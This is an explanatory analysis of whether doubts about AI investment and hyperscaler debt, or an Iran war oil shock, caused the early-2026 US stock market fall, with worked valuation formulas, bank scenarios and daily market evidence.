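The hyperscalers traditionally had less debt than other companies because their profits covered their investments. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS paper of 7 January 2026 by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, reported that AI had pushed their planned spending above the cash they produced. Issuing new shares would have been slow and costly, so they turned to debt.

The hyperscalers borrowed mainly by selling bonds, more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Most of the bonds run for more than five years, so the data centres have time to earn money before the debt falls due. In February 2026 Alphabet alone raised more than $30 billion, and by then the hyperscalers together held more debt than cash. Bond investors expected them to sell $285 billion of bonds in 2026, up from the $210 billion forecast in December,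 according to Tiger Brokers.

The hyperscalers also built data centres without reporting most of the debt as their own. In the arrangement the BIS economists described, a hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company to buy or build a data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake, and other investors put in the rest of the share capital. The company borrows from private credit funds and other large investors. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and its payments cover the interest and repay the loans. It may also guarantee part of the debt.

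The hyperscaler's accounts then show a yearly lease payment instead of a large upfront investment, and most of the debt stays with the separate company. The BIS economists called this "shadow borrowing". If demand for AI disappoints, the hyperscaler must still pay the rent, and it may also have to pay the lenders under its guarantees. Its reported debt can therefore understate what it has promised to pay. Banks are also exposed because they give these companies credit lines.

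Insurance against a hyperscaler's default became more expensive. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay. At a price of 1% a year, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year. Prices rose most for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. The BIS economists attributed the increase partly to uncertainty about what the projects would earn and partly to the volume of new debt, so it does not reflect fear of default alone. Prices in the wider corporate bond market remained stable.

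Aldasoro and his co-authors pointed to another possible warning. Private lenders charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers, yet AI companies' share prices implied exceptional profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows. Another possible explanation is that only shareholders benefit from exceptional profits, so a company with an ordinary risk of default and a small chance of enormous success could have both an average loan rate and a very high share price.

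Evercore's analysts judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. AI investment had increased by about 1% of US output, half as much as investment in information technology did during the dot-com boom. The analysts also considered the hyperscalers' debts healthy because they were lower than the typical S&P 500 company's.

Credit investors nevertheless grew more worried about AI. On 24 February, four days before the first strikes on Iran, BofA published a survey in which 23% of investors in highly rated bonds named an AI bubble as their main concern, up from 9% in December. Few of them worried about geopolitics, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026). The survey covered only 54 clients, so the 23% is about a dozen investors at most. The survey supports Hulbert's claim that the AI worries came first, but it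 also suggests that bond investors had not prepared for a war, which would have made the shock larger.

### Two fears that pull in opposite directions

Investors were selling shares in some companies because spending on AI might not pay off, and in software companies because AI might replace their products. Vivek Arya, who covers chip companies at BofA, thought this made no sense. He argued that if AI could make established software obsolete, the spending on data centres would be worthwhile, and if the spending didn't pay off, software companies had little to fear. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," his team wrote in a 3 February note described in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

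However, a share price reflects several possible futures, so both kinds of company can lose value even if only one of the fears can come true. Suppose investors valued a software company and a data-centre owner at 100 each, assuming AI would only help both. They then start to consider how each company might suffer.

| Company | Value if AI disappoints | Value if AI succeeds | Price at even odds | Price if success becomes 60% likely |
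|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 100 | 40 | 70 | 64 |
| Data-centre owner | 50 | 100 | 75 | 80 |

Both prices fall well below 100 when investors first take the risks seriously. After that, news about how well AI works should move the two prices in opposite directions. Shares did move that way on 26 February, when Nvidia fell 5.5% and a widely followed software fund rose 2.1%. But in the first week of February, the chip designer AMD fell 17% while software shares also fell sharply.

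Arya's argument also leaves out the possibility that both fears come true. AI might take software companies' customers while competition between AI suppliers keeps prices too low for data centre owners to recover their costs. Private credit funds would suffer most in that case, because by late 2025 they had lent more than $200 billion to AI companies on top of their software loans, though the two categories may overlap.

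Only the doubt about AI spending concerns a possible AI bubble, because it is about whether AI companies' profits can justify their share prices. Investors who feared for software companies assumed that AI would be useful enough to take over much of those companies' business, which is a reason to value AI companies more highly. The almost 30% fall in software shares is therefore no sign that Hulbert's bubble was bursting, though it did make the market more vulnerable, mainly through private credit.

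Strategists in BofA's European team took a much gloomier view than Arya in a note of 20 February. They observed that analysts expected worldwide earnings per share to grow by 17% a year for five years, which would more than double them. That forecast depended on AI companies earning large new profits without taking them from existing businesses, although profit margins were already at a record. If AI companies gained mostly at software companies' expense, the earnings of an index containing both would grow much more slowly. The strategists also thought shares in chip makers and other suppliers to data centres looked "stretched".

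### Strong earnings and an index near its record

The main reply to these worries was that companies were doing well. When three-quarters of S&P 500 companies had reported fourth-quarter results, earnings per share were 12% higher than a year before, according to Fortune (2026). Arya added that the big technology companies had enough customers but were short of power, land and components, and that these shortages would keep them from building too much.

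Strong profits do less to settle doubts about AI spending than they appear to, because of how companies record the cost of equipment. When a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, the seller records $100 billion of revenue at once, while the buyer records a cost of only $20 billion a year. Total profits in the index therefore rise while companies are building, whether or not the chips ever pay for themselves. Nvidia's record sales reflected its customers' spending and did not show what those customers would earn.

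The S&P 500 was still within 0.5% of its record three days before the war, when it closed at 6,946.13 on Wednesday 25 February. It had dropped that Monday as investors tried to sort AI's winners from its losers, but had recovered by Wednesday (Choe, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon*, 2026). Over February it lost only 0.9%, while the Russell 2000 gained 0.7% (S&P Global, *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February*, 2026).

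The BIS overview supports the idea that the index stayed steady because investors were moving money from some shares to others. It covers the period from 29 November to 5 March, so only its last few days fall during the war. Shares in large technology companies did poorly despite strong earnings, because investors worried about valuations and future spending. The Magnificent Seven made up nearly 35% of the S&P 500, and their losses began to drag on the index. But shares in banks, energy and industrial companies rose, as did many foreign markets, and share prices overall held up.

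Lori Calvasina of RBC Capital Markets thought that by mid-February investors had gone from moving money between shares in a healthy way to reducing their risk outright. She still leaned toward calling AI shares overdone rather than a bubble. The small loss for the month suggests that any retreat from shares was still limited.

Most fund managers were "uber-bullish" in BofA's February survey and held far more shares than usual, even though they ranked an AI bubble as the greatest risk to markets, according to Masoni (2026), in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*. They kept only 3.4% of their funds in cash, barely above January's record low of 3.2%, which left them little money to buy more shares if prices fell.

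## The case that the Iran war caused the fall

On 27 February, after two months of worry about AI, the S&P 500 was only 1.4% below its record. It lost another 7.8% over the next 21 trading days, all of them during the war. Many of the investors whom reporters quoted thought the cause was obvious. Bob Doll, chief investment officer of Crossmark Global Investments, said in Reuters' *Wall Street indexes rise after Trump postpones strikes on Iran's power plants* (2026), "it's all about the price of oil. Nothing else really matters". On 27 March, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Reels as Iran War Shatters Its Portfolio Defenses* (2026) described the market's declines as "sparked by the Iran war".

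The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave the fullest version of this view in April. Its *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), part of the Global Financial Stability Report, reported that global share prices had fallen 8% since February. According to the IMF, the war interrupted a six-month rally supported by rising profits, the hyperscalers' spending on AI and investors' optimism. Hulbert thought the AI-led market was already weakening, but the IMF saw "robust momentum" until the war stopped it.

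The IMF was assessing risks to the financial system and largely assumed the war's role in the selloff. The case therefore depends on the strength of the evidence for each step linking the strait's closure to American technology share prices.

### How much oil the world lost

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the flow of crude by more than 10 million barrels a day, or 13% of normal world supply, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). Losses in the energy crises of the 1970s were about 8%. Saudi Arabia could send at most 5 million barrels a day to the Red Sea by pipeline, and the record release from emergency reserves equalled only 20 days of the strait's lost traffic. Reopening the strait would not have ended the shortage, because by late March the fighting had severely damaged more than 40 energy sites in nine countries. Qatar expected to need up to five years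 to fully restore its capacity to export liquefied gas.

Oil prices react strongly to a shortage because drivers, airlines and factories can't quickly use less. If each 1% rise in price reduced demand by only 0.1% in the first months, the price of Brent would have had to quadruple, to about $290 a barrel, to reduce demand by 13%. It rose 56% between 27 February and 30 March. The BIS economists attributed the smaller rise to the release of reserves and to traders' conviction that the crisis would be short.

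If the $113 oil price already reflected expectations of a short war, any sign of a longer one could push it much higher. Strategists at the bank Macquarie thought oil might reach $200 if the war lasted until the end of June, according to Global News' *U.S. markets post 5th straight weekly loss amid Iran war uncertainty* (2026). Investors were reacting to the expected length of the shortage as well as its size.

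The United States would probably suffer less from higher oil prices than it did in the 1970s. The world economy needs over 60% less oil per unit of output than it did then, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Market Pulse* (2026). The United States also exports more energy than it imports. Economists at BNP Paribas therefore argued that higher prices would mostly move income from American drivers to American producers, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman raises recession odds to 30% on higher inflation, lower GDP outlook* (2026). But an oil company's profits do little for investors in technology shares, and higher interest rates reduce the value of shares regardless of who receives the oil money.

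### From oil to inflation and interest rates

By the first Thursday of the war, reporters were already describing the main ways that rising oil prices could hurt share prices. Investors worried that expensive oil would use up households' spending money, slow the world economy and push up interest rates, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 3/5/2026* (2026).

Interest rates depended on inflation. Higher oil prices raise inflation directly through petrol, which passed $4 a gallon in the United States on 31 March for the first time since 2022, and indirectly through the cost of moving goods. The IMF measured the expected effect using inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the actual inflation rate. The fixed rate is roughly the inflation that traders expect. By this measure, expected average inflation over the next two years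 rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points across several advanced and emerging economies.

Traders concluded that central banks would respond. The IMF found that markets had come to expect higher official interest rates than before, and in some countries expected rises instead of cuts. Dawn's *US stocks skid as Middle East turmoil fans inflation fear* reported that by 20 March traders thought the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise rates than to cut them by the end of 2026. Bloomberg's *Bonds and Stocks Sell Off as Oil Rally Extends* reported that the yield on two-year US government bonds jumped by as much as 0.18 percentage points on 19 March, to 3.95%. The ten-year yield rose from 3.97% before the war to 4.43% on 27 March.

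Adrian (2026), in *War in the Middle East Challenges Global Financial Stability*, identified inflation expectations as the main channel through which the war affected markets. He noted that short-term rates had risen more than long-term ones, as they would if investors expected central banks to act soon and the problem to fade later.

Forecasters disagreed about how long rates would stay high. Goldman's economists raised their forecast for December's US inflation rate by only 0.2 percentage points, to 3.1%, and still expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates twice before the end of the year. Bob Michele of JPMorgan thought inflation could persist well into the second half. The war added to an existing problem, since the inflation measure the Federal Reserve watches most closely had already risen in January, as the Associated Press noted on 13 March.

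Bond prices are some of the best evidence that the war caused the fall. Investors who fear that a bubble is bursting usually buy government bonds, which pushes bond prices up. This happened between 2000 and 2002, and again on 27 February, when worries about AI and private credit pulled shares down. In March, however, bonds and shares fell together. A new surge of inflation explains that better than doubts about AI do, because inflation lowers the prices of both.

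This evidence is limited because the IMF also attributed part of the rise in long-term yields to concern about government debt. And bonds would still have fallen if investors had also been growing more doubtful about AI, as long as their fear of inflation was stronger.

### Why higher rates hit fast-growing companies hardest

A share is worth the dividends it will pay, each reduced to allow for the wait. Suppose a company will pay a dividend D next year and raise it at a rate g every year after that, and investors require a return r. Next year's dividend is worth D/(1 + r) today, the following one D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. As long as r is larger than g, the terms add up to:

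price = D/(r − g)

Suppose two companies will each pay a dividend of $1 a share next year, and investors require an 8% return from both. The first company's dividends grow at 4% a year, so r − g is 4% and its share is worth $25. The second company's dividends grow at 5.5%, so r − g is 2.5% and its share is worth $40. The table shows how these values change if the required return rises by 0.25 or 0.46 percentage points. The larger figure is the rise in the ten-year yield between 27 February and 27 March.

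| Company | Price at 8% | Price at 8.25% | Change | Price at 8.46% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends grow 4% a year | $25.00 | $23.53 | −5.9% | $22.42 | −10.3% |
| Dividends grow 5.5% a year | $40.00 | $36.36 | −9.1% | $33.78 | −15.5% |

The faster-growing company loses more because more of its value comes from distant dividends, which a higher rate discounts over more years. Dividends due after the tenth year make up 79% of its price, compared with 69% for the slower-growing company. Technology companies resemble the faster-growing one, so higher rates could explain why a war over oil would hurt firms that use little of it.

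These losses are for a rate rise that lasts forever. If investors expected a quarter-point rise to last only two years, it would take less than 0.5% off either share, and the fast-growing company would lose hardly any more than the other. The size of this effect depends on how long the inflation would last, which Goldman and Michele disagree about.

Inflation can also raise dividends. A company that puts up its prices in line with everyone else's will have a higher g to match the higher r, and its share price need not change. Only a rise in rates beyond expected inflation does the damage. By that standard, most of the rise in yields probably counted. If inflation ran 0.3 to 0.8 points higher for two years and then returned to normal, it would add only 0.06 to 0.16 points a year to the ten-year average, a small part of 0.46. (The IMF's range covers several countries, so this is only a rough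 guide to the United States.)

The formula also predicts that the Nasdaq would fall noticeably further than the S&P 500. Between 27 February and 27 March, the Nasdaq fell 7.6% and the S&P 500 fell 7.4%. Technology companies spend little on fuel, so perhaps their profits were safer, which would have offset some of the harm from higher rates. But the small gap makes it hard to treat interest rates as the main reason technology shares fell in March.

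### Recession odds and expected profits

Economists raised their estimates of recession risk during March. Goldman raised its estimate from 20% to 25% on 12 March (Lichtenberg, *Goldman just raised recession odds to 25%*, 2026), and to 30% on 24 March. The consultancy EY-Parthenon put the risk at 40% and warned that it "could rapidly rise" if the conflict worsened (ABC News, *'Gut punch'*, 2026). Moody's Analytics put it as high as 48.6%, compared with the usual 15 to 20% (Fortune, 2026).

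Much of the alarming recession risk in these forecasts predated the war. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, argued that the odds had been close to even before the first strike. JPmorgan had already put them at 35%, according to fnnews (2026). The average in a Wall Street Journal survey of 50 economists rose from 27% in January to 32%, as Straight Arrow News' *Experts have worried about a recession for years* reported. Part of that increase came from news that employers had cut 92,000 jobs in February, a month that was nearly over when the war began. Goldman also cited the job cuts as a reason for its first revision.

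If the market would be worth 100 without a recession and 75 with one, raising the odds of a recession from 20% to 30% lowers its value from 95 to 92.5, a loss of 2.6%. Raising the odds from 27% to 32% lowers it by 1.3%. By this rough calculation, recession fears might explain between a sixth and a third of the market's wartime fall.

The weak job market and expensive oil were worse together than either would have been alone. After the jobs report of 6 March, the Associated Press called this combination the worst case for investors. A central bank normally cuts rates when employment weakens and raises them when inflation rises, and it can't do both. Because expensive oil adds to inflation, investors could no longer count on rate cuts to protect the economy as the job market weakened.

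JPMorgan's strategists, led by Dubravko Lakos-Bujas, thought investors were too focused on inflation and neglecting the harm to growth. Ponthus and Msika's *JPMorgan Strategists Say Investors Are Complacent On Iran War* reported the team's estimate that each lasting 10% rise in oil takes 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points off economic growth. Brent at $110 was about 52% above its pre-war price, which implies a loss of 0.8 to 1 point of growth. If oil stayed there all year, S&P 500 profit forecasts could drop by 2 to 5 points.

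Goldman's economists were much less worried and expected growth of 2.1% for the year. They assumed that the strait would be disrupted for about six weeks and that Brent would return to $80 by December. Most of the gap between the two banks' forecasts seems to come from JPMorgan's assumption that oil would stay expensive, so they may not have disagreed much about how oil affects the economy. JPMorgan also argued that four of the five oil shocks since the 1970s led to recessions. That is limited evidence, because five cases are few and an economy that uses much less oil may respond differently.

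Investors sold shares in companies that would suffer if households had to spend more on fuel. On 27 March, Norwegian Cruise Line fell 6.9%, Starbucks 4.8% and Chipotle 4.1%. When hopes for peace rose on 31 March, Norwegian gained 5.9% and United Airlines 8.1%. Doubts about AI do not easily explain these moves.

### The equity risk premium and the banks' scenarios

The equity risk premium is the extra return investors require to hold shares instead of safe government bonds. War can raise this premium by making very bad outcomes more likely, even if the most likely outcome stays the same. In the formula above, r is the bond yield plus the premium, so an equal rise in either has the same effect on the share price. If r − g starts at 4%, a one-percentage-point rise in the premium cuts the share price by 20%.

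In March, a much smaller rise in r, of about 0.34 points, would have been enough to produce the S&P 500's whole fall of 7.8% with no change in expected profits. The war was therefore easily large enough to account for the fall. But nobody can observe the premium directly. Analysts work it out from share prices using assumptions about profits and interest rates, so a higher premium can be used to explain almost any fall after the event.

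Measures of expected volatility are better evidence, as they rose sharply for both shares and bonds after the war began. But the IMF found that share prices had fallen less, and volatility had risen less, than after the tariff announcement of April 2025, the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 or the start of the COVID pandemic. It thought investors were mostly reducing large bets on rising prices rather than making new bets on a fall, and might be expecting a short war.

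While the S&P 500 was still falling, Goldman's strategists published estimates of how far it might drop. These estimates are more useful than explanations written later. According to Reuters' *Severe oil shock could drag S&P 500 down to 5,400, Goldman warns* (2026), the strategists expected the index to fall to 6,300 in a moderate shock to US growth and to about 5,400 in a severe oil shock. If neither happened, they still expected it to end the year at 7,600.

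The strategists also gave each scenario a forward price-earnings ratio, which is the index level divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. Dividing each scenario's index level by its ratio gives the profit forecast behind it.

| Goldman scenario | S&P 500 | Forward price-earnings ratio | Implied profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 7,600 | 21 | $362 |
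| Moderate growth shock | 6,300 | 19 | $332 |
| Severe oil shock | 5,400 | 16 | $338 |

The last two profit figures are both about 7 or 8% below the main forecast, and the small difference between them means little because the ratios are rounded. In the severe case the ratio falls by 24%, so most of the fall in share prices comes from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit, whether because of higher interest rates, a higher risk premium or lower hopes for growth. Expensive shares can fall further in this way than cheap ones.

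The S&P 500's low on 30 March, 6,343.72, was close to Goldman's figure for a moderate shock. It was slightly below the 6,400 to 6,500 range where Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley had expected the index to bottom out, according to Morningstar's *Two of Wall Street's biggest banks*. JPMorgan cut its year-end target from 7,500 to 7,200 and saw a risk of a fall towards 6,000 to 6,200, as investingLive's *JPMorgan cut S&P500 target to 7200 (from 7500)* (2026) reported. None of these strategists relied on a bursting bubble to project a fall as large as the one that occurred.

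Goldman's note cites AI as well as the war, however. The strategists had also lowered the price-to-earnings ratio in their main forecast from 22 to 21 because of uncertainty about AI. With profits unchanged, that alone would lower the index by about 4.5%.

### Days when shares moved with war news

Shares fell on bad news about the war and rose on hopeful news, sometimes within hours, as would be expected if the war was driving prices. On 9 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 1.5% when oil was near $120 a barrel. It ended the day 0.8% higher after hopes of a short war brought oil back towards $90, according to AP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/9/2026* (2026).

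On 12 March, Iran struck two oil tankers, and its supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, vowed to keep the Strait of Hormuz shut. Brent crude settled 9.2% higher that day, at $100.46 a barrel, according to AP's *Oil price jumps, stocks sink worldwide* (2026). "It's a sell first, ask questions later type of mentality," Ryan Detrick of the investment firm Carson Group said in Reuters' *Wall St ends sharply lower* (2026).

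The largest gain came on 31 March, after the reports that the fighting might end. AP's *The Dow surges more than 1,100 points as Wall Street soars* (2026) called it the S&P 500's best day since May 2025. The table shows these and four other days. The figures for 24 March come from CommBank's *US stocks track Iran optimism down* (2026), and those for 25 March come from CommBank's *Stocks up, oil down as Iran war keeps Wall Street volatile* (2026).

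| Date | News about the war | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Hopes grow that the war will be short | +0.8% | +1.4% | Drops from nearly $120 towards $90 during the day |
| 12 March | Iran hits two tankers and vows to keep the strait shut | −1.5% | −1.8% | Brent up 9.2% |
| 23 March | Trump postpones strikes on Iran's power plants | +1.1% | +1.4% | Down more than 10% |
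| 24 March | Hopes of a quick end fade | −0.4% | −0.8% | Up |
| 25 March | The US sends Iran a plan to pause the war | +0.5% | +0.8% | Down |
| 27 March | Fighting goes on although Trump has extended his deadline | −1.7% | −2.1% | Brent up 3.4% |
| 31 March | Reports suggest that both governments want to end the war | +2.9% | +3.8% | Brent down 3.2% |

Shares and oil moved in opposite directions on all seven days. If the two were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1 in 128, but this proves little because reporters had already linked these days to the war. A fair count would include every trading day, including 26 March, when several causes coincided.

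The order of events within a day is better evidence. On 23 March shares were lower until Trump announced that he had postponed the strikes. They then rose steeply and lost part of the gain after Iranian officials denied that any talks were under way, as WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/23/2026* (2026) reported. Fresh doubts about data centres are unlikely to have come and gone on the same timetable. Traders also cut the odds that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by December from 25% to about 12% that day, a fall in expected interest rates that fits the theory.

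The oil prices for 27 and 31 March are for delivery in June. On 31 March the price for delivery in May, the nearest month, rose instead. Shares had their best day in ten months while oil for immediate delivery was becoming scarcer. The prospect of a shorter war cheered investors, which fits the idea that they cared most about how long the shortage would last.

Other things also happened on these days. On 12 March, Morgan Stanley limited withdrawals from a private credit fund, and JPMorgan reduced the value of some of its loans to such funds. On 31 March, fund managers were closing their books for the quarter, and Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in the chip company Marvell. Nvidia's shares rose 5.6% and contributed more than any other stock to the S&P 500's rise.

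The Nasdaq moved more than the S&P 500 on every day in the table, whether the market rose or fell. Technology shares were clearly sensitive to the war, but they usually swing more than the rest of the market whatever the news, so these larger moves do not show that the war harmed them in particular.

Daily moves can show that war news was changing prices, but not how much of the month's loss the war caused. A market already close to a top might react to the same news in the same direction, perhaps more strongly.

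### Direct harm to AI companies' supplies

Apart from its effect on interest rates, the war might also have hurt AI companies in other ways, and the clearest risk was a helium shortage. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and cleaning because it conducts heat well and does not react with other chemicals. Few countries supply the gas, which comes from natural gas fields, and the Middle East accounts for about a third of the helium traded by sea. Many Asian economies relied heavily on Qatar for helium, and the closure of the strait had cut off Qatar's exports.

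According to the BIS, some large Asian technology companies said they had enough helium in stock to avoid immediate problems, but they grew more concerned as the war continued. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned on 27 March that a helium shortage could disrupt chip production and that markets were "overly optimistic". *The big stock market correction that Trump can't talk his way out* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that investors had not begun to allow for such effects. If so, helium was a reason to expect further losses but can't explain much of the fall that had already occurred.

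AI companies also build data centres in the Gulf and raise money there. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture. A long war could threaten both the data centres and the funding. But neither appears among the reasons for the market's moves in Reuters' reports of 12 and 23 March or AP's of 27 and 31 March, so there is little sign that either mattered much to investors on those days.

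The IMF warned that investment in AI could slow significantly if the war persisted. It was most concerned about companies that depend on circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. But Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote on 27 March that markets were "overreacting", because the shock was too small to outweigh spending on AI and other sources of US growth. In March, the war therefore probably affected AI companies mainly through interest rates and investors' anxiety, as it did most other companies.

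### Whether reporters can know why shares fell

Much of this case relies on daily market reports, whose explanations are open to doubt. Reporters have to explain every day's move by the evening, and during a war they can always cite the war. Oil was also in the news every day, so they could connect it to almost any fall in shares.

The classic support for this objection is *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), by David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers. They found it difficult to explain more than a third of the variation in US share returns using unexpected changes in economic measures such as output, inflation and interest rates. They also found that the market's response to major political and world events was often small. When they checked the causes newspapers had given for the 50 largest daily moves since the Second World War, many of those days had no major news that seemed large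 enough to explain the move.

Their work is a good reason to distrust the explanation for a day like 24 March, when the S&P 500 fell only 0.4%. It also weakens any argument from timing alone. The index often loses 5% in a month without a war, so the timing of this loss, after the first strikes, is only suggestive evidence that the war caused it.

Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Marco Sammon found more reason to trust newspapers' explanations of market moves. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021), they had people read newspapers from the day after each daily move of more than 2.5% in the US market since 1900, and record what cause each article gave and how clearly. The market tended to be calmer after moves with a clear cause, which would be unlikely if journalists were simply inventing reasons.

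However, the only day in March 2026 that would qualify for that study is 31 March, when shares rose. The worst daily falls were about 1.7%. The month's losses built up through moderate declines, which newspapers explain less reliably than they explain crashes.

The best answer to the objection comes from inflation swaps, interest-rate futures and government bonds, which trade in separate markets and whose prices don't depend on how reporters explained the fall in shares. After 28 February, all of them moved as they should after a large loss of oil. This makes it very hard to argue that the war was only a story that reporters attached to a fall with other causes, although it leaves open how far shares would have dropped if they had been cheaper when the war began.

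## The view that the war set off a fall that high valuations made worse

Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, thought a war would hurt expensive shares more than cheap ones. In a note published on 4 March, the third trading day of the war, he warned that equity risk premiums had mostly fallen back to their levels before the 2008 financial crisis, which left shares "more vulnerable to disappointments or shocks" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman’s top strategist warns stocks are flashing the same warning signs*).

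Henderson (2026) reports in *Goldman Strategists Say Buy Any Stocks Dip From Iran And AI* that every sector of the world market was expensive by the standards of the past 20 years. Companies whose profits rise and fall with the economy cost about as much, relative to profits, as companies with steadier profits. Investors had therefore left little room for bad news about growth.

Oppenheimer still expected any correction to be a buying opportunity and thought a deep bear market unlikely. Profit forecasts had risen since January, Goldman's economists expected the US economy to grow by 2.8% in 2026, and households, companies and banks had healthy finances. When he wrote, an index of world shares was only about 4% below its record (Chakravarty, 2026, *Goldman says global equities face correction risks, but bear market unlikely*), so most of the fall came after his forecast. The Nasdaq and the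 Dow then had corrections, but not bear markets.

His colleague Chris Hussey gave clients a similar account the same day, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs*. Hussey said enthusiasm for AI, a growing economy and the prospect of lower interest rates had supported the market. Doubts about AI emerged in January and February, and the war then threatened economic growth and the prospect of lower rates.

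The investment firm Man Group was more pessimistic at the end of March, when shares were near their low. According to GSFM's summary, the firm's note described a possible reckoning over returns on AI investment and a possible long energy shock. Man Group thought either alone "could be manageable", but found the combination "deeply concerning". Oppenheimer's view was slightly different, because he described one shock hitting a vulnerable market rather than two shocks that would do more harm together than separately. People who blame both causes can therefore disagree about whether to buy shares.

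### How much a low risk premium adds to a loss

Under the formula for share prices, D/(r − g), the same rise in the required return lowers prices more when the risk premium is low. Suppose two markets contain identical companies, but investors in one accept a return one percentage point lower, so that r − g is 4% in that market and 5% in the other. Shares then cost 25 times next year's dividends in the first and 20 times in the second. A war that raises the required return by 0.3 points in both markets would lower prices by 7.0% in the expensive one and 5.7% in the cheap one.

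The difference is only 1.3 points. High valuations add much more to a loss if the shock also makes investors notice risks they had been ignoring, and the premium rises further where it was lowest. If the required return rose by 0.5 points in the expensive market, prices there would fall by 11.1%. Such a rise is plausible, but nobody can observe how much the premium would have risen in March 2026 if it had started higher.

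World share prices fell because investors paid less for each dollar of expected profit. UBP's *Oil supply pressures turn persistent*, a weekly note from a Swiss private bank, put the fall between 28 February and late March at 8.4%. The forward price-earnings ratio fell about 11%, from 18.8 to 16.7. Since the ratio fell further than prices, analysts must have raised their profit forecasts by about 3%.

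This fits Oppenheimer's warning about valuations, but it would also fit a fall caused entirely by higher interest rates. The fall only brought the ratio back to its ten-year average, so shares could have fallen much further if investors had also begun to expect lower profits.

### Concentration and forced selling

The IMF examined several other ways an initial fall in prices could lead to a larger one, including the dominance of a few companies. By its measure, the sum of the squared weights of the companies in an index, the US and Korean markets were more concentrated than they had been for at least 95% of their recorded history. When seven companies make up 35% of an index, a 10% fall in their shares lowers the index by 3.5% even if no other share moves.

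Business ties between AI companies could make their shares fall together. IMF economists studied seven companies that supply, finance or buy from one another, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Between September and December 2025, their shares gained about 12% beyond what the wider market could explain. The economists attributed 7 percentage points of that gain to the shares' growing tendency to move together, a tendency that could also enlarge losses.

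Option dealers can add to a fall when they protect themselves against losses. Suppose a dealer has sold put options covering 1 million shares, and the options gain 30 cents per share for every dollar the share price falls. The dealer offsets the resulting loss by selling 300,000 borrowed shares, which earns a profit when the price falls. As the price drops, the options become more sensitive and gain 45 cents per dollar. To stay protected, the dealer must sell another 150,000 shares while the price is falling.

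A dealer who has bought options does the opposite, buying shares as they fall and selling them as they rise. Dealers were often in this position in calm periods, because many funds earned income by selling them options. The IMF thought the growth of these funds might help explain why the market had been so calm. In a shock, the funds may stop selling options just as other investors rush to buy protection, and dealers' hedging then starts to push prices down. The change can happen within minutes, since options that expire the same day make up about 60% of trading in S&P 500 options.

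Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of an index's daily return, must also sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund that promises double the return has $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to shares. If shares fall 5%, it loses $10, leaving $90 of investors' money and $190 of exposure. To get back to double, it must sell $10 of shares before the day ends, cutting its exposure to $180. A fund that promises triple the return and starts with the same $100 would have to sell $30 after the same fall. In general, a fund that multiplies returns by L must sell L(L − 1) times the percentage fall, times its assets at the start of the day.

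Such funds reportedly contributed to the one-day fall of 12% in South Korea's KOSPI index early in the war. But they are small compared with the whole stock market. After the IMF adjusted for market-wide moves, shares that these funds held heavily were more volatile than others only at times of stress.

Bonds can deepen a fall in shares if they fall at the same time. Some funds set the size of their holdings according to volatility, so they sell both when both become more volatile. Other investors lose the gains on bonds that used to offset their losses on shares. The IMF found that declines of at least 5% in the S&P 500 averaged about 9% between 2009 and 2020, and US government bonds rose each time. Since 2020 such declines have averaged about 17%, and bonds have often fallen too. More frequent supply disruptions, which raise inflation, probably explain much of the change.

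The market that AI companies had led upward had low risk premiums and was concentrated in a few companies. Option hedging, leveraged funds and falling bond prices, however, could enlarge a loss even if shares were cheap. Any losses they added in March therefore show that the financial system was fragile, but not that high valuations made the fall worse.

### Signs of forced selling in March

Some investors had to sell. Credit Bubble Bulletin (2026), a blog that collects market news, quoted a Bloomberg report that several of the world's biggest hedge funds lost money in March, including Citadel and Millennium, which are known for steady returns. The war had forced traders to unwind crowded positions, which are bets that many funds hold at once. The report did not show how much this selling lowered the S&P 500.

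The IMF nevertheless found that markets had stayed orderly. The gap between buying and selling prices, which widens when traders are reluctant to deal, had not grown much. The IMF called the fall in shares "relatively contained" and found that US shares had fallen less than those in Europe and emerging markets. It also judged that before the war, valuations in most advanced economies had been above its estimates of fair value but well below past peaks.

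Most of the IMF's analysis therefore concerned what might happen if the war continued. The moderate daily losses in the United States also suggest that forced selling played a limited part there. But a market can become much cheaper without a panic if investors decide they want a higher return for the risk.

### Why no percentage split is correct

Hulbert's view is close to Oppenheimer's, since both saw the market as vulnerable and the war as a possible trigger. They disagree about what shares would have done without the war and what the war would have done to a cheaper market, neither of which anyone could observe.

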